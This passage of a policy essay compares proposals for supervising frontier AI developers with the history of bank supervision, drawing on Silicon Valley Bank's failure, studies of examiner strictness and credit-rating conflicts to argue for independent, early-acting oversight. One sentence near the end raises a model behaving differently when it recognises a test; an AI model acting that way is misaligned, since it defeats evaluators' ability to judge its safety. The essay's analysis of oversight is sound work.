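Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. This would have given a public agency the final decision. Before issuing its first licence, the agency would have had to decide how much risk to accept. Two years later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

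Dario Amodei has made a narrower proposal, that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. An inspector could verify compliance by checking the dates, and nobody would need to estimate the probability of a disaster. However, a developer could still use a dangerous model after the wait unless another rule prevented it.

In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested an international research centre for the most advanced AI, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to watch for unsafe projects. This plan would help prevent one lax country from endangering everyone else, but it is the slowest of the three because the governments that host the leading developers would first have to agree to it.

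None of these proposals specifies a numerical level of tolerable risk. The agency Altman proposed could have set one, and an international body might too. Amodei's waiting period would work without one, which makes it the easiest to pass quickly, but it limits the speed of development more than the danger of any particular model.

### Asking a court to decide

Rather than wait for Congress, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

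If the nonprofits won, a judge would in effect decide how much risk is tolerable, at least for these companies. The judge would be independent of the developers and could compel them to hand over documents, which METR could not do at Anthropic. But the judge would apply a general law on business conduct, with no guidance from legislators on how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against new medicines. People in other countries, and patients who might benefit from AI, would not automatically have anyone to speak for them.

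The two bills would treat future suits like this one differently. The FRONTIER Act leaves states free to enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, so a similar suit could probably continue. Anthropic's draft, according to Hashim, would prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. If Congress passed the draft in that form and the Department of Commerce chose not to act, people who feared a catastrophe could no longer ask a state court to stop the model.

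## What bank supervision shows about whether checks work

Most of the checks proposed for AI developers have no track record yet, but American states began examining banks in the early 1800s. Economists have measured some of the effects of bank supervision, and official reviews describe in detail how it failed at particular banks.

### What a supervisor adds to a rule

Rules apply to every bank, while supervisors judge each bank individually on an ongoing basis and can object to practices that no rule forbids. Tarullo explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that banks need both because nobody can observe a bank's chance of failing. An environmental agency can measure a factory's smoke, but bank regulators have to limit things they can see, such as capital, and hope that doing so also limits the risk.

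Checks on banks often don't work. Early international rules required no capital for a bank's promise to lend if the promise lasted a year or less, so banks made many promises that ran for just under a year. Regulators later required capital for all committed credit lines, and Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer "uncommitted" ones and informally assure customers that they will honour them. Official reports do not show these assurances, so a supervisor has to be inside the bank to find them.

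An American supervisor who thinks a bank's risk appetite is excessive usually starts with criticism. The supervisor can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that obliges the bank to fix a problem, or a more urgent version that requires immediate action. Supervisors also rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5, usually once a year, on its capital, loans and other assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market prices. A poor rating makes the bank's deposit insurance more expensive.

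If criticism fails, supervisors can require more capital, block a merger, restrict the bank's growth, order it to stop an unsafe practice, fine it, remove its managers or close it. The steps short of closure matter a great deal. Until 1966 the federal deposit insurer could do little to a reckless bank except cancel its insurance, a penalty so drastic that the insurer was often reluctant to use it.

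### What happened when the supervisors left

The effect of supervision is hard to measure because supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them. A simple comparison would show that heavily supervised banks fail more often, much as people who see a doctor every week are sicker than people who don't.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) examines a case where supervision collapsed for a reason unrelated to the lenders. In 1983, the office that supervised savings and loan associations (lenders that mostly financed homes) in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly for better transport links. The move took a few months and the relocation packages were poor, so 37 of the 48 supervision staff resigned. Two field agents remained to watch almost 500 lenders spread over 550,000 square miles. Supervision took about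 two years to return to normal, and the rules stayed the same during that time.

The affected lenders increased the share of their total assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points. They also grew faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look larger. More of them later failed, and each failure cost the public insurance fund more, partly because insolvent lenders stayed open longer. Commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor, did not follow this pattern, so the local economy is unlikely to explain it.

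Hiring replacements took so long that in 1986 the national chairman sent in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks, according to slides by Kandrac and Schlusche. In an earlier version of their paper, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) report that the extra risk-taking stopped after these staff arrived.

This is strong evidence that supervision restrains risk, but it compares ordinary supervision with almost none. Congress had also just allowed these lenders into riskier businesses, so they had unusual opportunities to misbehave. The study can't show how much ten more examiners would achieve at a bank that already has twenty.

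Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied smaller differences in supervision. The Federal Reserve supervises banks through 12 districts, and staff time records show that the largest banks in each district get extra attention, even after accounting for their size, complexity and risk. A bank that ranks near the top by size in one district might rank much lower in another, so the researchers matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

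Matching can only adjust for differences that researchers can measure, and a region's most prominent bank may be cautious for other reasons. The result is also an average over many banks, so it suggests that attention helps in general but is weak evidence of whether supervisors will stop a particular bank heading for disaster.

### Seeing trouble and acting on it

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) tested how well supervisors' ratings predict bank failure. Its measure can be read as the chance that a method ranks a bank that will fail as riskier than one that will survive. Random guessing would score 0.5.

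| Failure predicted | Supervisors' ratings | Banks' financial data |
|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Four to five years ahead | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Supervisors are very good at recognising a bank that is already in trouble. They are worse than a calculation based on the bank's accounts at predicting trouble several years ahead, when correcting it would be cheaper. Rapid loan growth is an especially useful warning sign in that calculation.

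Correia and colleagues also estimated the effects of stricter supervision. State and federal examiners took turns at some banks, and the federal ones tended to be tougher. It was nearly random which examiner was due when the 2008 crisis began. Stricter supervision raised a bank's probability of failure by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.4 percent, because tougher examiners made banks admit their losses and closed more banks. They also closed failing banks about 430 days sooner. The cost to the insurance fund fell by about 9 percent of a failed bank's assets, though that estimate is based on only 116 failures.

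Strict supervision also had a downside. Between 2008 and 2013, loan growth was 5.8 percentage points lower at the strictly supervised banks. Some of the loans they didn't make would have gone to borrowers who could never repay, but some sound businesses probably went without credit too.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023 with about $212 billion in assets at its parent company. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision of the bank, along with many documents that supervisors normally keep secret.

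The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers deposited the money they had raised. Tarullo notes that 94 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, compared with about 45 percent across the industry, so nearly all its depositors had reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, whose value fell by roughly 6 percent for each percentage point that interest rates rose.

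The bank measured this risk in two ways. One estimated how a change in interest rates would affect its income over the next year, and the other how it would affect the bank's long-term value, meaning the present value of its assets minus that of its debts. The risk appetite statement that the board approved included only the income measure, and tested it only against a gradual *fall* in rates, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the parent company). A lower-level policy set a limit on the long-term measure. The bank had exceeded that limit on and off since 2017, and the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew.

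In April 2022 managers dealt with the breach by assuming that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer. A simplified example shows why this helped. A bank has $100 of bonds and $90 of deposits, and a one-point rise in rates cuts the value of the bonds by $6. If deposits stay for two years on average, the bank gains about $1.80 by paying the old, lower rate on them for that time, so its long-term value falls by $4.20. If managers assume four years instead, the gain doubles to $3.60 and the loss shrinks to $2.40, although the bank holds the same bonds.

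Silicon Valley Bank had little evidence for its new assumption, since most of its deposits were recent and its customers were unusual. During the same months it sold its hedges against rising rates, because managers were more worried about losing income if rates fell. Rates kept rising, and the bank was soon over the limit again.

The bank treated its liquidity the same way. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own test of whether it had enough ready cash for a crisis. At the end of August it was about $18 billion short over 30 days. Managers arranged some extra borrowing, but in October they also changed two assumptions, which reduced the calculated need by about $8 billion and $5 billion. JPMorgan's traders had got similar relief from a new risk model in 2012.

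Supervisors knew about most of this at the time.

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 examinations | The bank was over its long-term interest-rate limit | Gave informal advice and kept the rating "satisfactory" |
| November 2021 | Its planning for withdrawals had basic flaws | Issued six formal findings, but left the liquidity rating at "strong" until the following August |
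| January to April 2022 | Managers wanted to assume longer-lasting deposits, and their own review had found serious gaps in how they handled interest-rate risk | Recorded no concerns |
| May 2022 | The board's oversight, risk management and internal audit were ineffective | Issued three urgent findings |
| August 2022 | The same weaknesses remained | Lowered the management rating, in the first downgrade since 2017 |
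| October 2022 | The bank had eased its liquidity test while failing it | Planned to examine the change in 2023 |
| November 2022 | The bank's model predicted rising income while income was falling | Issued a formal finding and prepared a downgrade |

The bank failed before the last downgrade was final. It had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have committed the bank to specific fixes, but never delivered it.

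On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Managers expected another $100 billion to leave on 10 March, and regulators closed the bank that morning.

### Why the supervisors acted late

The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* gives several reasons for the delay. Supervisors treated the bank's good profits as a sign that its weaknesses were not urgent. They preferred to reach consensus and gather more evidence before acting. When a larger and more experienced team took over in 2021, it inherited a recent "satisfactory" rating, and staff wondered whether they could reasonably reverse it within months.

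Supervisors were also short of time. Their scheduled hours at the bank fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing fast. The new team had about 20 people, up from eight, but it put off a full examination of interest-rate risk until late 2023 to concentrate on governance and liquidity.

Policy had also changed. After a 2018 law, the Federal Reserve raised the size at which banks faced closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision by at least three years. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. No written policy required this. In 2021, staff dropped a planned agreement about the bank's computer systems because they didn't expect policymakers to support it. A blogger who writes about bank regulation called these the review's most interesting conclusions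 and also "the most nebulous" (bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*).

Kupiec (2023) drew a different lesson in testimony to the Senate, arguing that examiners put so much effort into the bank's models that they neglected basic risks obvious in the financial reports banks file. The two accounts are fairly compatible. The Federal Reserve also found that supervisors had criticised how the bank managed its liquidity while still describing the liquidity itself as sufficient.

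Tarullo warns that reviews of failures can be unfair to supervisors, because they leave out the banks that supervisors quietly fixed and because hard decisions look easy afterwards. But some of these decisions should have been easy at the time. A bank that responds to a failed test by changing the test gives its supervisor about as clear a warning as it can. The supervisors had the evidence and the power to act on it, but they had not agreed how much evidence was enough.

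### A risk appetite for the supervisor

Balan and Zamil think supervisors should decide in advance how much supervisory risk to accept. They define this as the risk that a supervisor fails to identify, address or reduce dangers in good time at the firms it oversees. Every supervisor accepts some of this risk, because nobody can examine everything, but few say how much.

Part of the risk is legal. A supervisor that acts early may be sued by the bank and lose, but one that waits for proof may see the bank collapse, and the public will ask why it didn't use its legal powers. Staff who fear the lawsuit more will tend to wait. Balan and Zamil propose five steps for making this choice openly and illustrate them with an imaginary authority.

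| Step | What the imaginary authority does |
|---|---|
| Define the risks | Counts both missed dangers and legal defeats |
| Choose a scale | Uses low, moderate and high tolerance |
| Write a statement | Has low tolerance for missing serious risks at large banks and moderate tolerance at small ones, and is willing to go to court to enforce early action |
| Add measures | Expects internal reviewers to overturn fewer than 5 to 10 percent of its ratings of large banks, and fewer than 15 to 20 percent for small ones |
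| Decide who checks | Makes its leaders responsible for the trade-offs, and has a separate team challenge decisions while supervisors are making them |

Two authorities already do something similar. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions has one framework for the whole organisation, with four levels of risk appetite from "very low" to "high". It has very low tolerance for mistakes that could damage the financial system and a high appetite for stepping in early, even when its information is imperfect. Every quarter, staff compare their own assessments with the leadership's expectations.

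The European Central Bank (ECB)'s framework is narrower and covers only how closely teams examine each part of a bank. A separate unit that reports to the chair of the supervisory board challenges teams that try to cover too much. The ECB's leaders have promised not to use hindsight to blame staff for reasonable choices about what to leave out.

Neither example comes with evidence that banks became safer. The American agency that supervises national banks published a similar statement in 2016, but its senior supervisors told Balan and Zamil that they no longer use it for internal governance. The European approach might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank, since its supervisors did set priorities but postponed the examination that mattered most. The Canadian emphasis on acting early fits that case better, because it would have given staff a written reason to downgrade the bank in 2021, provided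 their leaders meant it.

### How safe banks should be

How safe banks should be is a separate question from how far a supervisor tolerates its own mistakes. Tarullo points out that Congress has told supervisors to keep banks "safe and sound" but has never specified how safe. The standard can't mean perfectly safe, because a bank that took no risk could hardly lend to anyone.

In the 1960s, when there were few detailed rules, supervisors decided how much risk was acceptable one bank at a time. Today the capital and liquidity rules implicitly set that level, because the agencies that wrote them had to weigh more lending against more failures. Tarullo argues that supervisors should protect that balance. They should step in when a bank's practices undermine the safety a rule was meant to provide, but should not use their discretion to make the rule stricter. Silicon Valley Bank illustrates the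 difference, because its reported capital was well above the minimum but the rules let it ignore the fall in the value of its bonds. With the bonds at market prices, its $15 billion of equity at the end of 2022 would have been about minus $3 billion.

Political pressure can sway supervisors more easily when they have no clear standard, and in good times most of it favors leniency. In 2006 supervisors proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties objected that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many of them with large losses on such loans. Banks also notice and complain when a supervisor is too strict, but the public can't see when one is too lenient.

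Leaders can use this to loosen supervision without changing any rule. Under a change the Federal Reserve made in 2025, a large bank can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are "deficient", as long as its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. The Federal Reserve also planned to cut its supervision staff by 30 percent. Tarullo doubts that supervision would work reliably even under leaders who believed in it, and thinks AI tools may eventually be the best hope of improving it.

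An American supervisor of AI developers would start roughly where bank supervisors were in the 1960s. It would have no rule that defined, even implicitly, how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, so each decision about a model would help set that limit for the country.

### Reviewers who depend on their clients

Bank supervisors are public officials, whereas several AI proposals rely on private reviewers hired by the developer. Credit ratings show how this arrangement can go wrong. Before 2008, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate the securities. A bank could ask several agencies what rating to expect and then hire the most generous, so an agency that insisted on a lower rating risked losing the fee.

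The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. Regulators had relied on such ratings too. Tarullo notes that banks had to hold very little capital against top-rated mortgage securities that also carried a private guarantee.

The method of payment was only part of the problem. The agencies' models drew on years when house prices had mostly risen, and an agency with no conflict of interest could have made the same mistake. Companies also paid for the ratings of their ordinary bonds, and those ratings held up much better. But an agency rated the bonds of thousands of companies and could risk annoying one of them, whereas a few banks supplied much of the mortgage business. AI verifiers would also have only a few very large clients.

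Silicon Valley Bank also hired outside consultants. One consultant's study helped support the new assumption about deposits. In 2020, others assessed what the bank needed to do to meet the standards for larger banks, and helped carry out a plan that supervisors later found ineffective.

The FRONTIER Act bans audit fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Licensed verifiers would have stronger reasons to be honest, because the government would see their reports as soon as the developer did and could revoke their licences.

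The developer would still choose its own reviewer, which is how the trouble with ratings began. The government could instead assign verifiers for fixed terms and pay them from a levy on developers. Industry money need not compromise a check if the firm can't choose who receives it. Rotating the reviewers would also help expose lenient ones. Correia and colleagues found that banks were more likely to correct their accounts after an examination, especially one by the tougher federal examiners. A drawback of rotation is that some banks put off fixing problems until the strict examiners were due, according to research that Kandrac and Schlusche cite.

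### What a check on AI developers would need

A supervisor has to see inside the firm. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a summary of recent research, reports that on-site examinations and proximity make supervisors' information more valuable. AI might be easier to test than a bank. A supervisor can't put a real bank through a hundred crises, but can run a hundred attacks on a copy of a model, and the results are informative as long as the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. But American evaluators mostly depend on an invitation from the company, as METR did at Anthropic.

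Access is of little use without people who can interpret what they find. Silicon Valley Bank had about 20 supervisors in its last two years, and that was not enough. METR's team at Anthropic was much smaller and only temporary. To supervise several developers continuously, a government would need far more people and would have to compete with those developers to hire them.

Those people also need protection from the developer and their own leaders. A licensed verifier has more to fear from a large client, while a public official has more to fear from politicians who want the country to win a technological race. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors held back without being told to, which suggests that legal independence is not enough if people expect their superiors to overrule them.

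A stated standard would make it easier to tell when supervisors should act. Banks must hold minimum levels of capital and liquidity, and if a bank's capital falls below set levels, its supervisor must act. Neither American law nor the European code sets a comparable level for AI.

The FRONTIER Act is weakest on the power to act early, because it leaves most dangers short of an imminent catastrophe to future rules. The deposit insurer was in a similar position before 1966. An official whose only strong power is to shut down a valuable model will hesitate to use that power, and the developer will know that.

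Early action matters more for AI than for banks because there may be much less warning. Silicon Valley Bank lost its deposits in two days, but its position had been getting worse for over a year, and supervisors could track the decline through its reports. A model's safeguards could look sound until someone steals the model or finds a way around them, and the developer's accounts might show no loss beforehand. AI supervisors would have to restrict a successful company because of weak controls alone, which the Federal Reserve's staff found hardest to do.

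Supervisors of AI developers would also have no past catastrophes to learn from. Correia and colleagues could test bank ratings against the history of more than 11,000 banks, hundreds of which had failed. An AI supervisor could still test its judgement on events that happen often, for example by predicting how many attacks a filter will stop and then hiring a team to attack it. Accurate predictions would show that the supervisor understands the filter, but they wouldn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

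Since the evidence will rarely be conclusive, deadlines could partly replace proof as the trigger for action. If a developer had not fixed a serious weakness within 60 days, limits on the model could take effect automatically unless a named official gave written reasons for waiting. Under such a rule, the six findings of November 2021 would have forced supervisors to decide by January 2022 whether to restrict Silicon Valley Bank, which failed 14 months later.
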